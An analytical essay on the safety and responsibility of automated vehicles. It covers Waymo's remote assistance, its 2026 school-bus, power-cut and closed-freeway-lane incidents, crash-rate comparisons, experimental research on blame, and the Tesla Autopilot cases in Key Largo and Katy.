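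The car remains in control and makes the final decision. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, cites a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. He writes that cars usually resolve a query themselves before anyone answers it, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" when one is needed.

Remote assistants wait in a pool, take a request they are certified to handle, and then return to the pool, rather than watching over particular cars. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), or about one for every 43 cars. At 400,000 trips a week, each assistant on duty covered about 34 trips an hour. Waymo treats the exact ratio as a trade secret, and its fleet has grown since. If the number of assistants on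 duty had stayed the same until November, each would have covered 64 cars.

About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. The most experienced belong to an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions and the police. Members of this team also have the one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, they can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

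Critics have focused on the distance to the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* points out that a signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an overseas center, compared with 150 for an American one. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 7 meters in 250 milliseconds and about 145 meters in five seconds, a plausible time for a person to read a question, look at the scene and reply. The person's response time therefore matters much more than the distance to the center. Remote assistance is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and McNamara says it isn't meant to.

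A remote assistant also has to understand a scene from scratch, as Lu's participants did with their traffic clips. The job is easier in that assistants answer a narrow question and can rewind. But it is harder than a Level 3 driver's because they have not been in the car and may never have seen the street.

Companies therefore design their vehicles to manage without an answer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a driverless Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars should likewise find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. These measures don't protect against a wrong answer.

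### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before a remote assistant made it worse. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, links 12 traffic citations to this fault. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

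On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

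The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the assistant's mistake. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driver's license or received outdated video, but neither seems likely. Waymo's assistants without American licenses work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a short delay in the video would not have hidden them. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. The assistant might have seen the passing traffic and concluded that the bus was not loading, but this is a guess.

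The case shows a limit on the car's ability to reject advice. A car can reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, because it has its own evidence that the path is unsafe. In Austin, the car requested help with a question it could not resolve with confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. Its first response had been right, but the answer it received was wrong.

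Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring a second person to confirm when an assistant tells a stopped car that the signals are off. One assistant's word that they are on would be enough to keep the car waiting. Wrongly reporting that the signals are off may send the car toward a child, while the opposite mistake only makes it wait a little longer. The second check would cause some delays behind parked buses, which seems a small drawback.

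In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether Waymo's 2025 software update had remedied the school-bus violations. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

### The San Francisco power cut

Remote staff can share their time among thousands of cars because the cars seldom need help at the same moment. This did not hold in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals over a large area and the cars' requests for help arrived together.

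California expects human drivers to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo designed its cars to do the same. But the cars sometimes checked with a remote assistant before crossing. A Waymo spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that because of the scale of the outage, some cars stood still longer than usual "to confirm the state of the affected intersections". The company described a "concentrated spike" in requests for help. Residents photographed Waymo cars blocking intersections and others being carried away on flatbed trucks.

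A calculation with invented numbers, except for the 70 assistants, shows how quickly such a system can slow down. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 210 requests a minute. The rest of the fleet uses 60 of these, which leaves 150 for the city without power. If 800 cars are driving there, each can get an answer only once every 5.3 minutes on average. A car that normally drives for two minutes between requests would then spend more than three minutes stopped at an intersection each time. With 200 cars, almost no car would have to queue for an assistant.

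The real situation was probably less tidy, because a car waiting in an intersection holds up other traffic, which may create new and stranger situations where the next car needs remote help. Human taxi drivers would also have had traffic jams, but each would have used their own judgment at each intersection, while Waymo's cars shared one small pool of remote staff.

The cars also sent separate requests to confirm the effects of a power outage that the electricity company and the city already knew about. When a signal appears dark to a single car, its lamp may be broken, or the car's cameras may have failed to detect its light. If the cars had received word that the whole district had lost power, they would have had much less to confirm. In terms of distributed situation awareness, the information existed in the system, but nobody had a quick way to give it to every car. Roadside radio units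 at the intersections might not have solved this, since they need power too.

Waymo could let its cars cross dark intersections without confirmation from remote staff. This would reduce the staff's workload but remove a check that Waymo had thought worth having. Adding staff would keep the check, though the extra people would have little to do on ordinary days. The city could also order the cars out of the area, which California's newer rules make easier.

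### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In San Francisco, the cars sent so many requests for help that staff were slow to respond. A car that misreads a scene without flagging any uncertainty may not send a request at all, and staff who wait for requests are unlikely to catch the error. This may partly explain why Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes in 2026.

The first cases that led to a recall were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another of Waymo's submissions, attributes the incidents to cars either failing to recognize the construction zones or giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have detected the cones correctly and still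 treated the closed lane as safer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates its software and starts to return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
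| November 5 | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 17 | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has stopped freeway trips elsewhere |
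| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls |

The incidents came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on April 19, seven in the Bay Area on May 18 and three on each of two days in November. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones, so a second Waymo car is a poor backup for the first. Human drivers make mistakes at closures too, but their mistakes differ from one driver to the next, and a driver who sees the car in front go wrong may hold back.

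*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote in May that their car had driven through cones and away from the police, and that they had "felt utterly helpless". The passenger had noticed the danger that the car had missed, but found no way to make the car respond to it.

Waymo's summer update was supposed to help its cars recognize construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. The company also set out to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. These links were sensible because the road authority knows about a planned closure days ahead. The network model of connected roads predicts that vehicles will become the most prominent agents in such exchanges, but that prominence does not help if a car gives too little weight to the information it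 receives.

The eleven incidents in October and November show that the update was not enough. Waymo has reported no collisions or injuries from them, but with so few events, this rules out only a very high risk to road crews. Even if each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of eleven entries without one.

### What a weaving patrol car means

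In a traffic break, a Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind it and stop anyone from passing. This opens a gap ahead where crews can clear debris or a crash. On November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break. Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

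In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time without knowing what it was. Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car anyway, reasonably assuming that an officer weaving with the lights on did not want to be passed.

That response takes several inferences. As the patrol car moves from one side of the road to the other, it leaves lanes empty for a few seconds at a time, and each one looks like room to pass. A human driver understands the weaving as a single message to everyone behind that no lane is open, even an empty one. The lights show that the driver is a police officer and not a drunk. The slow speed suggests that the officer wants to hold traffic back instead of chasing someone. Because the other drivers are also holding back, a newcomer can copy them without knowing why.

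In Endsley's terms, the software probably failed at comprehension more than perception. The Waymo car must have detected the patrol car, since it tried to go around it. It apparently treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle with free space beside it, although Waymo has not published a detailed explanation. Stanton and colleagues warned that agents who communicate through behavior and custom can confuse newcomers. The software was such a newcomer, and unlike Hogan, it did not become more cautious when it encountered something unfamiliar.

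Engineers could add a rule that cars must never pass a patrol car weaving with its lights on, but police officers improvise, and each rule covers only the situations someone has thought of. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic is not a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a freeway that the car isn't allowed to use.

One of these improvised situations led to the second November recall. Waymo's 2024 description of remote assistance lists obeying a crossing guard among the common situations its cars can handle alone. In a later incident, a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but a collision followed after something hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a truck assumes the officer is still there and the last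 signal still applies. Waymo's system had received the information it needed but failed to keep it, as with the pedestrian's earlier positions in Tempe. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

### The ban, the pause and the recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, amended Waymo's permits on November 11. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, despite the corrections Waymo had made after the May incidents.

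Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's taxis continued on surface streets, and Potter reports that the company was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

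The closed-lane recall covers the entire fleet, but as of November 30 it had no final remedy. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The California DMV has set no date for lifting the state's ban, which will remain at least until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle.

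A state can restrict thousands of Waymo cars by changing one company's permit, but it cannot keep every careless human driver off freeways within a few days. Because the cars are uniform, they repeat the same mistakes, but a single ban can stop all of them from doing so. The DMV and Waymo have to recognize the pattern first, though, and three more incidents took place between the traffic break and the ban.

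### California's 2026 rules as new links

In April 2026, California adopted rules that give public authorities three more ways to reach driverless-car companies. Stanton and Harvey's broken-links method is useful for considering them.

| New link | What it carries | Where it would help | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responders call the company, which must answer within 30 seconds | A request, such as to move a car | A car blocking an emergency scene | The person who answers may not be able to solve the problem quickly |
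| Authorities send an electronic order for cars to leave an area | Which streets to clear or avoid | A power cut, fire or shooting | Nobody sends the order, or the cars cannot get out |
| Police send the company a notice of noncompliance | A record of what a car did wrong | Repeated violations of the same kind | The notice arrives after the danger has passed |

The 30-second rule suits a car that has already stopped, because the officer has no driver to speak to and the rule requires someone to answer the officer's call. It would help little during a traffic break, when the officer would have to call while swerving across a freeway. A car traveling at 65 miles per hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds.

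Electronic orders could have helped in the San Francisco power cut, because one message would have reached every car in the area without the overloaded remote staff having to handle each car separately. An order would have worked best in the first few minutes, when it would have kept other cars from entering. An hour later, many cars were already stuck, and any car leaving the darkened district would have had to cross more dark intersections, each of which could have prompted another request to the staff.

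Such orders are less suited to problems that develop in seconds. When a Highway Patrol officer starts a traffic break, somebody would have to mark out the affected stretch of freeway, send the order and keep updating its boundaries as the patrol car moves. The driverless car still has to detect and interpret the officer's actions with its own sensors.

The notices of noncompliance work over weeks instead of seconds. A police officer usually gives a traffic ticket to a driver, who may drive more carefully afterward. When a car has no driver, the ticket has to reach someone who can change the software, and one change can affect the whole fleet. Texas police had already cited Waymo for passing school buses, and Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in such incidents. But the later violations suggest that the company can receive such information, change its software and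 still not solve the problem. A notice is most useful if the DMV also checks whether the remedy worked.

All three links lead to the company instead of the car, so its staff are responsible for turning a message into something the fleet can use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for duties on companies that operate driverless cars.

### How often the cars crash

These failures attracted attention partly because Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do. McNamara wrote in his February 2026 letter that over their first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter reports that by November, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

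Waymo divides the number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, and compares this rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate is harder to measure, because researchers can count crashes reported to the police but have to estimate how far people drove and how many minor crashes went unreported. The comparison is more reliable for serious crashes, which seldom go unreported, but these are also rarer, so their rate is less precise.

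Comparing Waymo's taxis with human drivers in the same areas avoids the worst error, which would be comparing taxis in sunny cities with all American driving. Other differences remain, because the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. That average is a fair standard for deciding whether a driverless taxi is safer than the traffic it joins, but it is less useful for deciding whether the taxi drives better than a sober professional in a new car.

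The record also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over roughly 3.3 trillion miles. At that rate, about one and a half deaths would be expected in 127 million miles, so even a fleet as dangerous as the average driver could easily have had none. With three times the mileage, the expected number would still be only between four and five. The evidence for a reduction in injuries is much stronger.

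The record also includes little freeway driving. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025, so most of the 127 million miles must have been on surface streets. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence of how the cars behave at 65 miles per hour beside a road crew.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash, such as the incidents involving the Austin school bus, the US 101 closure and the traffic break. Waymo could reasonably reply that human drivers do such things too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin. But a person who drives through cones is usually making an individual mistake, whereas the Waymo cars shared a fault that could recur every night until someone fixed it. The DMV could conclude that this risk was unacceptable without disputing the company's crash figures.

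Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles receive remote help, and all seven refused to answer. The office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. More importantly for safety, outsiders cannot tell without these figures how much the low crash rate depends on the staff. The rate reflects the combined performance of cars, remote assistants, roadside crews and operating restrictions. If the cars rarely need remote help, the rate should hold even when the staff are overloaded, but otherwise it may not.

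Despite the year's failures, the evidence favors Waymo's cars over the average human driver by a wide margin on surface streets. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is large enough that accounting for the objections to the human benchmark would probably shrink it but not eliminate it. Waymo has, however, stopped running its cars on freeways with closed lanes.

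## Judging blame after a crash

When a Waymo car drives into a closed lane, nobody is behind the wheel, so regulators look to the company. When a car has a driver, the driver is the more obvious one to blame. But the driver, the car and its maker may each hold part of the knowledge that driving requires. Whether they should also share responsibility for a crash depends on which of the three senses of responsibility we mean.

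Every person and object involved in a task can share causal responsibility for an accident. If a printer had put a wrong number on one of the speed cards in Hutchins's cockpit, the card, the pilot who chose it and the pilot who checked the speed bugs against it could all help to cause a stall. The card has no duties, but the printer, the airline and both pilots do, and each pilot has a full duty to check even though the other has it too. Liability depends on the law, which may make one party pay all the damages or divide them among the parties by percentage.

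### The moral crumple zone

People judging a crash from outside may not divide responsibility carefully. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

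One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators then shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite repeated trouble with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog that night.

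The idea makes two claims that need separate evidence: that the person had little control, and that they received more blame than their control warranted. The Tempe crash fits the second claim better than the first. Vasquez, the operator, was not watching the road and would have had a real chance to prevent the death if she had been, whereas the Three Mile Island operators were watching their instruments, which misled them. But only Vasquez was convicted, and the managers who had made her the last defense faced no charges, so the blame was still lopsided.

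Without an independent measure of control, any operator who is blamed could be called a moral crumple zone, including one who deserves the blame. Elish's cases also cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments can show how blame depends on who was driving, because they change only that and keep the other facts of the crash the same.

### When driver and car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing.

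Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. Their answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them. The similarity suggests that people judging a crash do not readily separate causing harm from deserving blame.

When only the backup driver made a mistake, people blamed humans and machines about equally. The results of the first study, which had 786 participants, imply an average blame rating of about 86 for a person who wrongly swerved and 82 for a machine that did the same, which is not a significant difference. When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed the machine less. The averages for this case are from the second study, which had 382 participants, and those for human drivers come from adding up the published regression coefficients.

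| Who was driving when both failed to avoid the pedestrian | Rating of the person | Rating of the car and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person drives, machine is the backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, person is the backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine drives alone | No human driver | 75.6 |

The machine makes the same mistake in the last two rows, but having a person as the backup lowers the rating of the car and its maker by 16 points. Similarly, in the first study, a machine that was driving was rated 68.0 when its backup was another machine and 57.2 when its backup was a person. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the difference.

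In a third study, with 586 participants, the human or machine driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Participants did not judge humans and machines significantly differently, so the leniency toward machines may not extend to every kind of crash.

Awad and colleagues expect juries to share this leniency and put too little pressure on carmakers, and therefore suggest that safety may require federal rules as well as lawsuits. In support, they cite the Williston crash, after which the press spread an unfounded rumor that the Tesla's driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. A single crash is weak support, and jurors hear far more evidence than someone reading a short description. The experiments show that a human backup can shield a manufacturer from blame, but not that the backup had little control, because the descriptions did not vary how able the person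 was to step in.

### Blame when the driver could do little

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, varied exactly that. They gave 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash, 50 people to each. In all five, the car had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The descriptions differed in what the driver had been doing:

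- watching the car and the road with full attention;
- looking for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds;
- briefly wondering what to have for dinner;
- reading news articles on the screen for a few minutes;
- daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants understood that distraction makes a takeover harder. On a 100-point scale, they rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than the attentive driver, and those who rated awareness lower also tended to rate the ability to take control lower. But they still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than the attentive one, and a driver's perceived ability to take control had no significant effect on responsibility ratings. Overall, they rated the driver an estimated 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer.

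People can reasonably blame a driver who chooses to read the news, because she helped create her own inability to respond, much as a drunk driver does. That argument does not work for a driver whose mind wandered, yet participants blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those who were reading. It works even less well for the driver who was paying full attention, but participants still held her more responsible than the car or its maker. This last result is the best evidence here for Elish's idea, since that driver was following the rules and had almost no time to respond.

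Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, which included causal, moral and legal responsibility as well as the driver's role. A participant who gave the driver a high rating may therefore have meant only that it was the driver's job to watch the road, which would be correct but would not imply that she deserved punishment. The comparison between short and long distraction is also flawed, at least in the published summary, because the long daydream there lasts only "a few seconds".

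People who might face such blame themselves can judge in the same way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances whose crews would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 named the onboard crew as most responsible, eight named the driving system or its manufacturer, and five named the fire department. For an emergency trip, 19 still named the crew. These respondents may have been expressing a professional duty to everyone in and around their vehicle more than a belief about control. One said they would not switch the automation on if drivers might be held responsible for crashes that happen while it is running.

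### Measuring how one road user limits another

If neither bystanders nor professionals reliably match blame to control, an objective measure might help. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, propose one for traffic. Their idea is that a road user who takes away another's safe options bears some causal responsibility for what happens to the other. The score for the effect of road user *i* on road user *j* is:

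FeAR(*i*, *j*) = (*N* − *n*) / *N*

Here *n* is the number of safe moves *j* has, given what *i* actually did, and *N* is the number *j* would have had if *i* had made the move everyone expected. George and colleagues call this move the "move de rigueur". They add a tiny amount to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and limit scores to between −1 and 1.

In their simplest example, two cars stand in a single lane made of square cells, with one empty cell between them. A car can stay where it is or move up to four cells in either direction. The expected move is to stay still. If the rear car does so, the front car has six safe moves: back one cell, stay, or forward one, two, three or four cells.

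| What the rear car does | Safe moves left for the front car | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still, as expected | 6 | (6 − 6) / 6 = 0 |
| Moves forward one cell, into the gap | 5 | (6 − 5) / 6 = 0.17 |
| Backs away one cell | 7 | (6 − 7) / 6 = −0.17 |

George and colleagues call a move with a positive score assertive and one with a negative score courteous. A score of 1 means one car has left the other with no safe move, and so bears full causal responsibility for the other car's state.

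The result depends on what the front car was expected to do. Suppose it stays still, leaving the rear car four safe moves instead of the five it would have had if the front car had moved forward one cell. The front car scores 0 if the norm is to stand still, but (5 − 4) / 5, or 0.2, if the norm is to keep moving, as on a highway. This makes sense, since stopping in the center lane of Interstate 10 is a less acceptable way to limit other drivers than parking at the curb. But someone has to choose the norm before the calculation starts, and in a disputed crash the parties may disagree about what it should be.

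The score also counts all safe moves equally, whether a gentle slowdown or an emergency swerve. It covers a single instant and assumes everyone has perfect information, so it doesn't account for anyone who was looking at a phone or could not see around a truck. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cells with continuous motion and measures the range of accelerations that would avoid a collision. This version can handle, for example, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. It still assumes everyone can accelerate equally hard in every direction, which cars cannot do.

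A larger limitation for automated cars is that the measure treats each vehicle as one agent. In the Tempe crash, it could estimate how far the Volvo reduced Herzberg's options, but not how to divide that contribution between Vasquez, the software and Uber. It can help establish causal responsibility between road users, which George and colleagues regard as a prerequisite for blame and liability, but duties inside the car need a different kind of analysis.

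### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a standard for designing automated systems so that people keep some control over them and responsibility for them. Its tracking condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Its tracing condition requires that behavior to be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own role well enough to answer for what it does.

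The Waymo car that tried to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the officer's reason for weaving. A partially automated car fails the tracing condition if its driver cannot predict what it will do or regain control in time, even if the terms of use name her as responsible. In these terms, a person is a moral crumple zone when others trace responsibility to her without giving her the knowledge and ability to bear it.

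Under the standard of meaningful human control, the people in control can be outside the car. Regulators, manufacturers and drivers can each supply some of the reasons that a system follows, and each can be responsible for different parts of its behavior. This makes the standard suitable for driverless cars and compatible with a distributed account of driving, but it is hard to test. In May 2026, George, Suryana and colleagues tried to test it in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* by comparing what drivers did with how much control and responsibility they felt they had.

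Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 drove along a virtual two-lane road at the Delft University of Technology. The car stayed at 50 kilometers per hour, and participants could only steer. The car repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to pass slower vehicles. Each person drove once without automation, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. Under traded control, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than a slight force, and began to resume about a second after the driver let go. On every automated drive, the car at some point steered toward a motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had not stepped in.

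Drivers reacted faster to this failure with shared control than with traded control, needed less force on the wheel, and kept a larger time margin from the motorcycle. This is useful evidence for proposals like that of Plebe and colleagues, although both designs were deliberately simple. For example, the traded version gave no takeover request.

Drivers' feelings were mostly unrelated to their behavior. After each drive, they rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behavior, and confirmed one. The confirmed link was that the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 15 predictions. How often drivers took over and how far they departed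 from the car's planned path did not predict how responsible they felt. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control, the opposite of the prediction, but this result is weaker and could be due to chance.

The one confirmed link also points to a risk. The car was following a recorded path and could not understand anyone, yet drivers felt understood when the steering happened not to resist them. A manufacturer could therefore tune a car to make its driver feel in control without giving her more control, and a questionnaire would not detect the difference.

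In written comments, several drivers said they felt more responsible in dangerous moments and less so on straight or quiet stretches. One felt less responsible under traded control with no hands on the wheel, and another under shared control when the car seemed to force a move. These impressions come from a small, young group, mostly at one university, who had been told that the car might fail and then saw it fail on every automated drive. George and colleagues treat the results as a trial of their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

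### The Florida Autopilot verdict

Juries have to assign blame using the measures available now. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it while driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was injured.

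In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for McGee, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* gives a larger total of $329 million. The figures agree if the jury set full compensation at about $129 million and Tesla owes 33% of that, or $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled a separate lawsuit.

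Tesla was therefore assigned a third of the fault but ordered to pay nearly three-quarters of the total damages. The fault percentages divide responsibility for one crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave badly even when the driver contributed more to the crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury had no basis for such a punishment after finding the driver mainly responsible, but that finding does not rule out punitive damages. The foundation also disputes whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law, which is a separate question.

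McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that he also testified he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Judge Beth Bloom cited this testimony when she ruled before the trial that his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible. She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately, partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in an owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

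The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. On appeal, business groups supporting Tesla reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that these features were not customary in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. They add that the driver, McGee, had overridden the car's assistance by pressing the accelerator and steering with one hand.

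The point about the accelerator is a good argument against the braking claim, since few drivers expect a car to brake while they are pressing the accelerator. It is less persuasive against the other two claims, because the car could have acted earlier by refusing to switch Autopilot on or by interrupting a driver who kept looking away. The argument from custom matters under one of Florida's two tests for a defective design, which asks what ordinary consumers expect. It carries less weight under the other, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, because a manufacturer could have adopted such a design before its competitors did.

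Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

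The verdict only partly contradicts Awad and colleagues' prediction that juries would be too easy on manufacturers, because the jurors assigned the human twice as much fault as the company. The victims were bystanders, which may have influenced the verdict. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

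### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers must turn right. The car went straight, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver, a 44-year-old man alone in the car, told police that its self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026).

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, gives a fuller account. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Tesla executive had given a similar account three days after the crash, adding that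 the accelerator was still down after the impact.

| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Driver's account | He expected Autopilot to avoid the collision | The software was on |
| Accelerator | Pressed, according to Tesla's supporters | Fully pressed, according to the NTSB |
| Argument about the maker | It left out features and warnings that could have prevented the crash | The NTSB has made no finding |
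| Outcome so far | Jury assigns 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla; appeal pending | Driver charged with manslaughter; investigation continues |

The driver's statement and the car's data do not necessarily conflict. He had switched the software on and may have believed it was still controlling the car's speed. The recorded pedal position is strong evidence that his foot, not the software, made the car accelerate. Without that record, investigators would have had mainly his word and a neighbor's security video, which could not show his foot.

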